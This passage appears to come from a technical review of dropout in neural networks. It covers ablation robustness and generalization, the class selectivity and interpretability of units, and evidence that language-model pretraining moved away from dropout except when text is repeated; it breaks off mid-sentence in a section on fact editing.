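*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a language model with 72 billion parameters collapses after losing three particular neurons out of 1.1 billion. Randomly ablating a tenth of the neurons would remove all three only about once in a thousand attempts.

Some researchers therefore rank the units before ablating them. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) ablates units from most to least active, then in the opposite order, and uses the two curves to predict generalization.

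### Correlation and cause

The correlation of 0.914 does not show that relying little on single units makes a network generalize well. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate among their 200 networks to obtain a wide range of test accuracy, and the learning rate could affect both generalization and robustness to ablation without either affecting the other. The clusters make this more plausible, since a few distinct types of solution could produce most of the overall correlation, although Morcos and colleagues reported that the correlation was also present within clusters. The 96 combinations in the other experiment differed in learning rate and batch size, so its correlation has the same weakness.

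A better test is whether a measure still predicts generalization once the training settings are known. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, used such a test on 550 networks from a competition, all with nearly perfect training accuracy. They plotted accuracy against the strength of a disturbance, much as in ablation curves, but the disturbance mixed another image into the input or an early layer. Measures based on these curves beat the winning entry on most of the competition's eight tasks.

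Robustness can therefore contain information that the settings do not. But robustness to mixed images predicted generalization better than robustness to Gaussian noise did, and Schiff and colleagues did not test ablation. The strength of the prediction also varied widely between network designs, with one of their measures scoring 34.3 for one design on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for another (higher is better). *Position* (2025) argues that many measures of generalization are fragile and recommends checking whether a measure holds up under small changes in training that barely affect performance. Without such checks, it is hard to tell whether a measure reflects a real cause.

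A network's robustness to ablation can also change without affecting generalization. Replacing each unit in the last hidden layer with 100 copies, and dividing their outgoing weights by 100, leaves the output and test accuracy the same. But ablating a random half of the units now roughly halves each original unit's contribution, instead of completely removing half of the contributions. Apart from the output biases, this roughly halves all the class scores and leaves their order almost unchanged. The same change could make even a network that has memorized random labels robust, without improving its accuracy on new images.

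Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, came close to running this experiment through training. Their networks had 256 units in the first hidden layer and learned addition modulo 31. With standard training, some units received much smaller gradients than others, and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, left them almost unused. In a second set of networks, the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every unit in this layer. Both sets learned the same method of addition, but the second spread it over far more units.

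| | Standard training | Equalized gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Effective number of units | 154 | 254 |
| Area under the curve, random order | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Area under the curve, largest outgoing weights first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Units removed before accuracy fell below 0.5, most harmful first | 23 | 61 |
| Share removed with accuracy still above 0.9, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |

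The equalized networks were more robust in three of the four tests but generalized slightly worse. When Sager and colleagues equalized the gradients only after a network had learned to generalize, its computation spread across the units while test accuracy stayed above 0.98. The last row of the table shows that the order in which units are ablated can reverse the ranking, because the standard networks have many nearly unused units that can be removed first without harming performance. Dropout also spread the computation, but it changed other properties of the network too, so it was less suitable for isolating the effect.

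Image classifiers can also become more robust to ablation without becoming more accurate. *AL2* (2020) proposes an extra training penalty on activations and treats a larger area under the ablation curve as evidence of better generalization. For part of training, however, networks with dropout had a larger area with the penalty than without it but performed similarly.

So robustness to ablation is not sufficient for generalization, though some kinds of redundancy may still help. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of units in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and removed the rest without retraining. About 100 of 512 units were enough to keep training accuracy near 100% on CIFAR-10, and about 50 of 512 were enough on a digit task.

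Test error was more sensitive to the number of units kept, w. Above a minimum number, the gap between the test error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank in proportion to 1/√w, as the error of an average of w independent measurements does. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer contains several versions of the same features with independent errors, and that the network improves by averaging them.

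Mori and Mignacco found this kind of redundancy with dropout, where units learn the same feature but make different errors. Exact copies would flatten the ablation curve just as well without improving the network's answers, so the area under the curve cannot be used to tell the two apart. Such redundancy can also arise without dropout. Doimo and colleagues found it in networks trained with weight decay, once training had reached zero error, but not in networks trained without regularization, even when the layers were wide.

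Dropout may also improve generalization through the damage it does during training, and robustness may be a by-product. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) removed whole filters from two convolutional networks at intervals during training on CIFAR-10. They compared ways of choosing the filters and measured stability as the share of accuracy that remained immediately after each removal. Less stable training led to better final accuracy, and the correlation between stability and accuracy was −0.73 in one network and −0.43 in the other. The benefit remained when the removed parts were later put back, so it did not depend on making the network smaller.

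Once removals were very damaging, making them more damaging no longer helped. Stability also depended on which filters were removed, so these correlations do not contradict the finding that finished networks with flatter ablation curves tend to generalize better. They suggest that a network can benefit from losing units it still relies on, if it has time to adapt. Bartoldson and colleagues compare this effect to that of training with noise, including dropout.

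## Selectivity and interpretability of units trained with dropout

Ablation curves show how much a network depends on its units, but not what those units respond to. In an image classifier, the simplest way to find out is to compare a unit's activity across classes.

### Class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues average a unit's activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all other classes, the unit's class selectivity is

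(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for all classes and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. A unit that averages 4 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.6. For a feature map, the activation is first averaged over all positions.

The selectivity index doesn't capture information about several classes at once. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for only one class has a selectivity of 1 and provides 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is on for five classes has a selectivity of 0.38 but provides 1 bit. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered class selectivity while increasing the information that feature maps carried about the class.

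Class selectivity differs from monosemanticity. A unit that detects only wheels is monosemantic, but it responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low. Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels.

### Selective units and accuracy

Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and compared the increase in test loss with the unit's selectivity. In a perceptron trained on handwritten digits, the loss increase was almost unrelated to selectivity, with a Spearman correlation of 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through its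 most selective units could be misleading.

Zhou and colleagues replied that measuring overall accuracy misses what selective units do. Their place classifier used AlexNet, an early convolutional design. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

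More than half of the units in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class its removal would harm most. They fitted the predictor on three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

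However, the largest accuracy loss among 365 classes is a noisy measure. Each class had 200 validation images, so ten changed answers shift its accuracy by 5 points, and the worst-hit class can lose several points by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed to compare units with directions that were not units.

### Units compared with random directions

To make this comparison, they removed a random direction from a layer's activations by rotating the activations at random, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating the result back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. Removing a unit also hurt overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

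*Network Dissection* (2017) tests a unit's interpretability by comparing the image regions where the unit is strongly active with regions that people have labelled with almost 1,200 visual concepts. If the overlap with a concept is large enough, the unit counts as a detector for it. A random rotation of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

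Rotation did not destroy the information in the layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, retrained the layers above conv5 on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about equally well whether or not its concepts line up with units.

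These AlexNets used dropout only in their fully connected layers. Concepts in conv5, which had no dropout, still aligned with units, so a layer does not need dropout to have interpretable units. The ReLU in conv5 already privileges the unit axes.

### Whether networks need selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity during training, because removing a selective unit from a trained network does not show whether the network needed to learn selective units. The other units have already adapted to its presence. They added the term −α × (average class selectivity) to the loss, so that a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

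In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell further below that. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting.

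A network could reduce a penalty on the class selectivity of individual units by rotating its selective directions away from the unit axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. On average, this maximum also fell, so the penalty did more than rotate the features. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which may have kept their selective directions and only rotated them away from the unit axes.

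These results do not contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. A network may use its bed detector to recognize bedrooms, but a differently trained network could recognize them just as well without one. If dropout makes units less selective, that alone does not necessarily lower accuracy.

The claim that dropout makes units less selective has less support than its repetition suggests. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a review, lists dropout among the techniques found to reduce selectivity and cites Morcos and colleagues. But Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity between networks with and without batch normalization, and for dropout they measured only robustness to ablation.

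### Dropout on a convolutional layer

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing the claim by training a version of their AlexNet with channel dropout on conv5 at a rate of 0.5. Both this network and the baseline had ordinary dropout in the two fully connected layers that follow.

The network with channel dropout was 2% less accurate than the baseline. Removing any one conv5 unit did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and far fewer conv5 units matched a visual concept. In conv4, the layer below, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout spreads information about each class across conv5 units, and that conv4 compensates by becoming more specialized.

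Exact copies could also explain the smaller damage in conv5. The network might have several identical bed detectors, for example, each still perfectly selective for beds. But copies would not reduce the number of units that match a concept, so the fall in that number is better evidence that individual units became more mixed or less distinct.

The evidence is still not conclusive, because the less accurate network may have learned fewer concepts. This would be consistent with the drop in effective features that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports for small networks. Zhou and colleagues did not report the random-rotation test for the network with channel dropout. If removing its units did no more damage than removing random directions, that would suggest features had moved off the unit axes.

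### Dropout in the layers above

*Network Dissection* reports that AlexNet's conv5 layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors when the researchers removed dropout from the fully connected layers, although conv5 itself had no dropout in either version. Accuracy also fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Three other networks trained with dropout from different initial weights had similar numbers of detectors to one another, so the change probably wasn't due to the starting weights alone.

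Dropout was associated with more object detectors in conv5 when applied to later layers, and with fewer interpretable units when applied to conv5 itself. Dropout may spread information within the layer it masks and encourage specialization in the layer below, which would explain both results. The change that Zhou and colleagues saw in conv4 is consistent with this explanation. However, damage to the worst-hit class and the number of object detectors are different measures, and no experiment varied only the position of the masks.

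### Sparser activations

Srivastava and colleagues found that units in their digit autoencoder detected edges, strokes and spots when trained with dropout. Dropout also made the activations sparse, although the loss had no term encouraging sparsity. On a batch of test images, the activations with dropout had a sharp peak at zero and few units were highly active, whereas without dropout a large share of the activations were far from zero.

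The dropout penalty discourages constant activity that the next layer's biases can supply instead, so dropout may lower units' average activity. This would raise class selectivity even if the difference between a unit's responses to different classes stayed the same. Suppose a unit averages 3 for its preferred class and 2 for the others. Its selectivity, the difference between these averages divided by their sum, is 0.2. If training lowers all its activations by 1.5, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5 and selectivity rises to 0.5, but the difference is still 1. A difference in selectivity between networks trained with and without dropout could therefore come from a change in the units' average activity.

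Dropout can also make activations sparser without making features more local. Srivastava and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns the probability distribution of its inputs, on the same kind of data. Dropout again made the hidden units' activity much sparser and left fewer units unused, but the features were coarser than the sharply defined strokes learned without dropout. The clean strokes in the autoencoder are therefore not a general effect of dropout, even on similar data.

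### Counting strictly selective units

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used a stricter criterion than class selectivity. They counted a unit as a local code for a class if its activations for examples of that class were all higher, or all lower, than its activations for all other examples, by a clear margin. Their networks had one hidden layer and sorted artificial 500-bit patterns into ten classes. Each class had its own block of bits that were always on, and the rest were partly random.

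They trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout rate:

| Dropout rate | Average number of local codes | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 0.7 | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 0.9 | 73.8 | 0–125 |

All the networks classified every pattern correctly, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the trend. The averages are precise to within about 0.3, so the small fall at a dropout rate of 0.2 is also real. In the toy models with two hidden units, features likewise avoided the unit axes at low dropout rates and lined up with them above about 0.5. The networks are too different to be sure that the same explanation applies to both, but both results are reasons not to judge dropout from a single rate.

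Gale and colleagues suggest that local codes protect against noise because dropout leaves a local code untouched most of the time, while it always removes part of a distributed one. Like the similar argument about superposition, this argument is based on how often dropout disturbs a code, not how badly. Their second suggestion, that the network keeps duplicate local codes, is more convincing. At a dropout rate of 0.9, there were about seven local codes per class, and at least one of seven units stays on 52% of the time, compared with 10% for a single unit.

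The result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, because the networks had to produce a 50-bit pattern for each class. When Gale and colleagues instead gave each class its own output unit, as image classifiers do, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer. They therefore expected few local codes in the layer just before a classifier's output.

### Clearer but more redundant units

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured interpretability without a fixed list of concepts. For each unit in a network's penultimate layer, they collected the 50 images that activated it most, cropped to the relevant part. They then used DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, to turn each image into a vector, so that images with similar content have similar vectors. From these vectors they calculated three scores:

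- **Clarity** is the average similarity between a unit's top images.
- **Polysemanticity** is how much the images differ between two groups, after an algorithm has sorted them into the two groups that fit best.
- **Redundancy** is how similar each unit's images are to those of the most similar other unit, averaged over the layer.

In studies with human raters, the researchers' measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity between units all had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

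The experiments compared networks trained on a small part of ImageNet with and without dropout at a rate of 0.4. A separate comparison added a penalty on the average size of the penultimate layer's activations. The next table gives the scores in percent before and after each change. VGG-13 is a plain convolutional network, and the ResNets are deeper networks whose layers add to a running total.

| Network | Change | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
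|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Dropout | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 | Activation penalty | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | Dropout | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | Activation penalty | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |
| ResNet-34 | Dropout | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
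| ResNet-34 | Activation penalty | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Dropout | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Activation penalty | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |

Dropout made units clearer and more redundant in both versions of VGG-13, but reduced polysemanticity only in the version with batch normalization. It barely affected the ResNets, where the differences are not much larger than the 0.6-point gap between the two clarity scores for ResNet-50 trained with neither dropout nor the activation penalty. The activation penalty improved clarity in every network and usually reduced redundancy, though not in VGG-13 with batch normalization.

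Dropout makes activations sparser, but it does not seem to act like a weak activation penalty. In plain VGG-13, dropout raised redundancy scores, while the penalty lowered them sharply. This agrees with the simple case of a single feature, which a penalty on absolute activations pushes onto one unit and dropout spreads over several.

Redundancy here means that units respond most strongly to similar images, which doesn't show that they serve the same function. Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and a striped fish look alike but may serve to recognize different animals. Their scores also cover only a unit's strongest responses. In one example, a unit in the network without dropout responded to both flamingo feathers and sunsets, while the top images for its closest match in the network with dropout showed only flamingo feathers. The unit trained with dropout might still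 respond weakly to sunsets.

### Whether the studies conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. A layer with several clear bed detectors would have high clarity and high redundancy in the test by Dreyer and colleagues, and removing one detector would do little damage in the test by Zhou and colleagues, so those two findings are compatible. The results that do conflict are that dropout reduced the number of interpretable units in AlexNet but made units clearer in VGG-13 and, at high rates, more selective in the networks with artificial data.

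The experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| Network | Where dropout changed | Rate | Classes | Units examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv5 | 0.5 | 365 | 256 in conv5 |
| AlexNet | Fully connected layers | Standard setting removed | 205 | 256 in conv5 |
| Network for artificial patterns | Hidden layer | 0.2 to 0.9 | 10 | Hidden layer |
| VGG-13 | Hidden units | 0.4 | 26 | More than 500 in the penultimate layer |

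The number of units per class may explain much of the tension. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a feature needs four exact copies to be available 94% of the time. With four copies of each feature, the 256 units of conv5 could hold only 64 features, a small number for distinguishing 365 kinds of place. Mixing features across units would use the layer more efficiently. VGG-13 had about 19 units for each of its 26 classes, and the networks for artificial patterns also had far more hidden units than classes, so both had enough units to duplicate features without mixing them.

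This explanation is untested, but a wider layer would offer a test. In *Network Dissection*, widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units in a version of AlexNet without the fully connected layers produced many more concept detectors at similar accuracy. If channel dropout makes units hard to interpret because the layer lacks space, applying dropout to the wider layer should eliminate fewer interpretable units, and more of those that remain should be duplicates.

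## Why language model pretraining largely stopped using dropout

Image classifiers usually train on each picture many times. Vision Transformers, for example, typically train on ImageNet for many epochs, such as 300 (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*). Large language models usually make only one pass, or a few, over their pretraining text. A model that trains on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so it has less need for dropout.

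### Rates in published models

The original transformer used a dropout rate of 0.1 in its base version and 0.3 in its large English-to-German version. Liu and colleagues report in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that the best-known models that followed, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, used a rate of 0.1. Google then turned dropout off when pretraining T5 1.1, a revised version of T5, but advised users to turn it back on for fine-tuning.

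Most later models seem to have been pretrained without dropout, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The published training configurations for Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, set the dropout rates to zero. The paper on Meta's LLaMA lists weight decay and gradient clipping values but doesn't mention dropout. Xue and colleagues count LLaMA among the models without dropout, along with GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla and Gopher. They are probably right about LLaMA, but an unreported rate is weaker evidence than a reported rate of zero. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish such settings.

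A dropout rate of zero is also the usual default in recent research. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models in the style of OLMoE, an open model related to OLMo, and used dropout only when testing its effects.

Galactica, a large model with 120 billion parameters, did use dropout. Its developers trained it for four epochs on 106 billion tokens and credited the quality of their data for the lack of overfitting. Xue and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the better explanation, since high-quality text did not prevent overfitting in their experiments.

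### Why a single pass leaves little to prevent

Before a model trains on a new batch of text, its weights do not depend on that batch, so its average loss on the batch is the same as on any unseen text of the same kind. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers the test loss too. On a second pass, the weights already reflect the batch, and the model can lower its training loss by memorizing the text without getting better at predicting new text.

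Jha and colleagues measured this difference in models that each trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Some models trained on 1.6 billion different tokens once, and others trained on 50 million tokens 32 times. The dense model has 80 million parameters and uses all of them for every token. The mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward part with 64 smaller experts, and a router sends each token to four of them. It has 244 million parameters but uses only about 80 million for each token. The held-out loss is an average over 11 text collections.

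| Model | Passes over the text | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 |
| Mixture of experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Mixture of experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

The training and held-out losses are close after a single pass, and part of the gap may come from differences between the training text and the held-out collections. After 32 passes, the training loss is lower and the held-out loss is much higher, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

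Dropout still has drawbacks when there is little overfitting to prevent. It uses up some of the model's capacity and, as in the linear networks, makes the learned outputs too small. This shrinkage can be worthwhile if it also weakens chance patterns that the network has learned from a small dataset, but there are fewer such patterns when every batch is new. Xue and colleagues also suspect that dropout slows learning when data are plentiful.

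Dropout can, in principle, still help when a model sees each example only once. The networks that Mori and Mignacco analysed were trained this way, and dropout improved them when the labels were noisy. Text is noisy in a similar sense, because many different words can follow the same opening. Whether dropout helps in single-epoch pretraining therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Pretraining with and without dropout

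Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, for a single epoch. They compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 using four measures:

- **Language modelling loss**, which measures how well a model predicts text.
- **BLiMP**, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
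- **SQuAD**, in which a model answers questions about a passage.
- **MNLI**, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Models pretrained without dropout performed better on all four. Knowledge edits also worked at least as well on these models. Liu and colleagues kept dropout at 0.1 to 0.15 for fine-tuning, so their results apply only to dropout in pretraining.

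They also tested early dropout, which applies the masks only at the start of training, in this case for the first 35%. It also gave worse results than no dropout. Earlier work on image classifiers had proposed early dropout for networks that underfit, meaning they fail to fit even their training data. Single-epoch language models were plausible candidates because they are far from memorizing their text.

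The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Larger models overfit more readily when text is repeated, but single-pass training does not repeat text, so there is no obvious reason for the result to reverse at larger sizes.

### Repeated text

Some repetition is common even in training runs described as single-epoch. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia but for less than one epoch on its web crawl. Jha and colleagues say that repeating some or all of the training data is now standard practice because developers are running short of new text.

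Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. In the dense models tested, held-out loss rose slightly at eight passes and sharply above 64. The mixture-of-experts models began to degrade at four passes and did worse than the dense models at 32.

Xue and colleagues compared the effect of dropout on new and repeated text in T5 Base, using the model's accuracy at filling in masked tokens:

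| Training text | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, read once | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, read 256 times | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.9 points when the model was trained on new text, but raised it by 1.2 points when the text was repeated, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to repetition. The drop on new text agrees with the result of Liu and colleagues and extends it to a third type of transformer.

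Dropout also worked when it was added partway through training. Xue and colleagues trained a larger T5 model without dropout for about the first 16 passes through the repeated text, then used a rate of 0.1. The model learned faster at first and ended up about as good as one trained with dropout throughout. This schedule is the reverse of early dropout, and the result fits the overfitting explanation, since the masks are needed only once the model has begun to memorize.

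Larger models needed more dropout than smaller ones trained on the same text. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy still declined slightly late in training with a dropout rate of 0.1, and rates of 0.2 and 0.3 worked best.

Jha and colleagues tested dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer, as in the original transformer. High rates hurt performance when the training text was repeated only a few times, but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition. With strong enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones even when the text was repeated more than 64 times. No method they tried fully made up for the lack of new text.

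Jha and colleagues also removed one expert at a time from finished models and measured the increase in held-out loss. Removing the typical expert increased the loss more in models trained with more repetition. Dropout reduced this increase, whatever the amount of repetition. They suspect that dropout leads the model to represent features in several ways, but they did not examine the features.

### Which part of the transformer to mask

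*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares dropout in different places in a 600-million-parameter model trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Dropout on the attention weights at a rate of 0.1 stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved benchmark scores. The same rate on the hidden units of the feed-forward layers improved both the loss and the scores. A rate of 0.3 also worked well there, but 0.5 was too high.

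Without dropout, validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes, but benchmark scores did not begin to fall until about 84. A regularizer can therefore prevent the loss from rising without making the model more capable.

Gao and colleagues also trained a diffusion language model, which learns to restore randomly masked tokens anywhere in a text. All the other models predict the next token. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

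| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, with weight decay of 0.1 | 46.83% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Dropout of 0.1 on feed-forward hidden units | 51.30% |

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about dropout. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 1 billion tokens for 96 epochs and tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Dropout improved the models that predict the next token, but they still did worse than the diffusion model.

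Dropout helped in both studies, but the diffusion model's advantage over standard training differed between them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, that advantage was only 1.25 points, so dropout had a smaller gap to close.

The strength of weight decay may also matter. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With weight decay of 0.1, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. Much stronger weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. They conclude that earlier comparisons favoured diffusion mostly because the next-token models had too little regularization.

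### Weight decay as an alternative

Strong weight decay is now the main alternative to dropout for training on repeated text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned weight decay for models trained on 200 million tokens. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion, compared with the usual 0.1. With the tuned values, larger models always did better, whereas with 0.1 the largest model did worse than a smaller one.

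Other studies found little benefit from weight decay, possibly because of the settings they used. Jha and colleagues tried values only up to 0.4. When Xue and colleagues combined weight decay with dropout, training failed altogether, so that run doesn't show how well the combination can work.

Weight decay involves a similar trade-off. Jha and colleagues cite *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), in which a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70% when the training data was repeated many times, but made single-epoch training worse.

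Developers can also combine dropout with weight decay. qlabs-eng (2026) runs an open contest to train the best model on a small, fixed amount of text. The starting recipe for its one-hour track uses a 2.7-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 1.6. The recipe's developers found that dropout improved results even with heavy weight decay.

Some masking methods avoid switching off single units. Xu and colleagues added a second training loss computed on text with randomly masked tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters that already had strong weight decay, this lowered the validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Jha and colleagues set the whole output of a feed-forward part to zero for randomly chosen tokens. This helped about as much as ordinary dropout at high repetition and did less harm at low repetition. Like weight decay, neither method singles out the unit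 axes, so the return of repeated text need not bring back noise that singles them out.

### Dropout in fine-tuning

A model pretrained without dropout may still have been fine-tuned with it. Fine-tuning usually uses a much smaller dataset than pretraining, often with several passes over it, so overfitting is again a concern.

Dropout at this stage may also help a model keep what it has learned. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes experiments in which a model with 135 million parameters was pretrained, post-trained on a particular kind of data, and then fine-tuned further. Applying dropout during post-training improved the trade-off between learning the final task and retaining earlier abilities. Among models that retained the post-training data equally well, those trained with dropout also had a lower loss on general web text. Mixing a small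 amount of general text into post-training had a similar benefit.

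## What training without dropout means for analysing neurons

Much of the early research on the inner workings of language models used GPT-2 and BERT, which were pretrained with dropout. Most current models were pretrained without it, so a finding about GPT-2's neurons could depend on dropout and might not apply to newer models.

### Neurons in the feed-forward layers

Even without dropout, activation functions make a transformer's feed-forward neurons a privileged basis, so researchers still have a reason to examine them one at a time.

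Dropout may not have affected these neurons much even in GPT-2 and BERT. Both models largely follow the original transformer, which applies dropout masks to the output of each feed-forward layer, after the neurons' contributions are summed. Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream receives a total of 2, either from one neuron or from two neurons that write 1 each. Masks on the output add noise with a variance of 4λ in both cases. Masks on the neurons themselves would add a variance of 4λ with one neuron but only 2λ with two.

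Dropout masks on the output therefore give the network no direct reason to spread a feature over several neurons. Copying a neuron doesn't protect against noise in its inputs either, because both copies receive the same noisy inputs. So dropout alone is unlikely to be the reason many GPT-2 neurons have no simple explanation, although this argument leaves out any indirect effect of dropout on what the model learns.

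### Coordinates of the residual stream

Training without dropout removes one cause of a privileged basis in the residual stream, but the Adam optimizer can still privilege the same axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared the residual streams of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small model pretrained without dropout. Each copy started from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation of those activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the original copy.

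The fitted rotations looked random. Their distance from the identity matrix was within 0.1% of 32, the value expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This shows that unit 100 in one copy has no special connection to unit 100 in another, but it doesn't show that the axes within each copy are arbitrary, because renumbering the units at random would give a distance of about 31.97. McCann also found that the eigenvalues matched those of random rotations, but a random renumbering has nearly evenly spread eigenvalues too. A more direct test would check whether a single entry dominates each row of the fitted rotation.

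Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, read features from single coordinates of the residual stream in four recent models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, they took 50 tokens and scored how well the sign of each coordinate separated them from the rest of the vocabulary, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The best coordinate for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average, compared with about 0.65 for the best coordinate on random sets of tokens. Combining the signs of all high-scoring coordinates identified the concepts almost perfectly.

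The signs carry a lot of information, but this doesn't make single coordinates the natural units of analysis. If a concept shifts the activation vector along an arbitrary direction, it shifts most coordinates a little, and their signs together can reveal the concept in any basis. Repeating the analysis after a random rotation, as Elhage and colleagues did for kurtosis, would control for this. Nalagatla and colleagues' interventions also suggest that concepts are spread across many coordinates. Flipping a concept's signs made the model less likely to produce the concept's words, but only when they flipped at least 200 to 500 coordinates together.

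### Editing facts

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu and colleagues compared how easily they could change facts in BERT models pretrained with and without dropout. They used a collection of facts that each appear in several phrasings, and swapped the answers, so that a country might get another country's capital. They taught each model the new facts using most of the phrasings and tested it on the others, with dropout switched off throughout. They used two editing methods:

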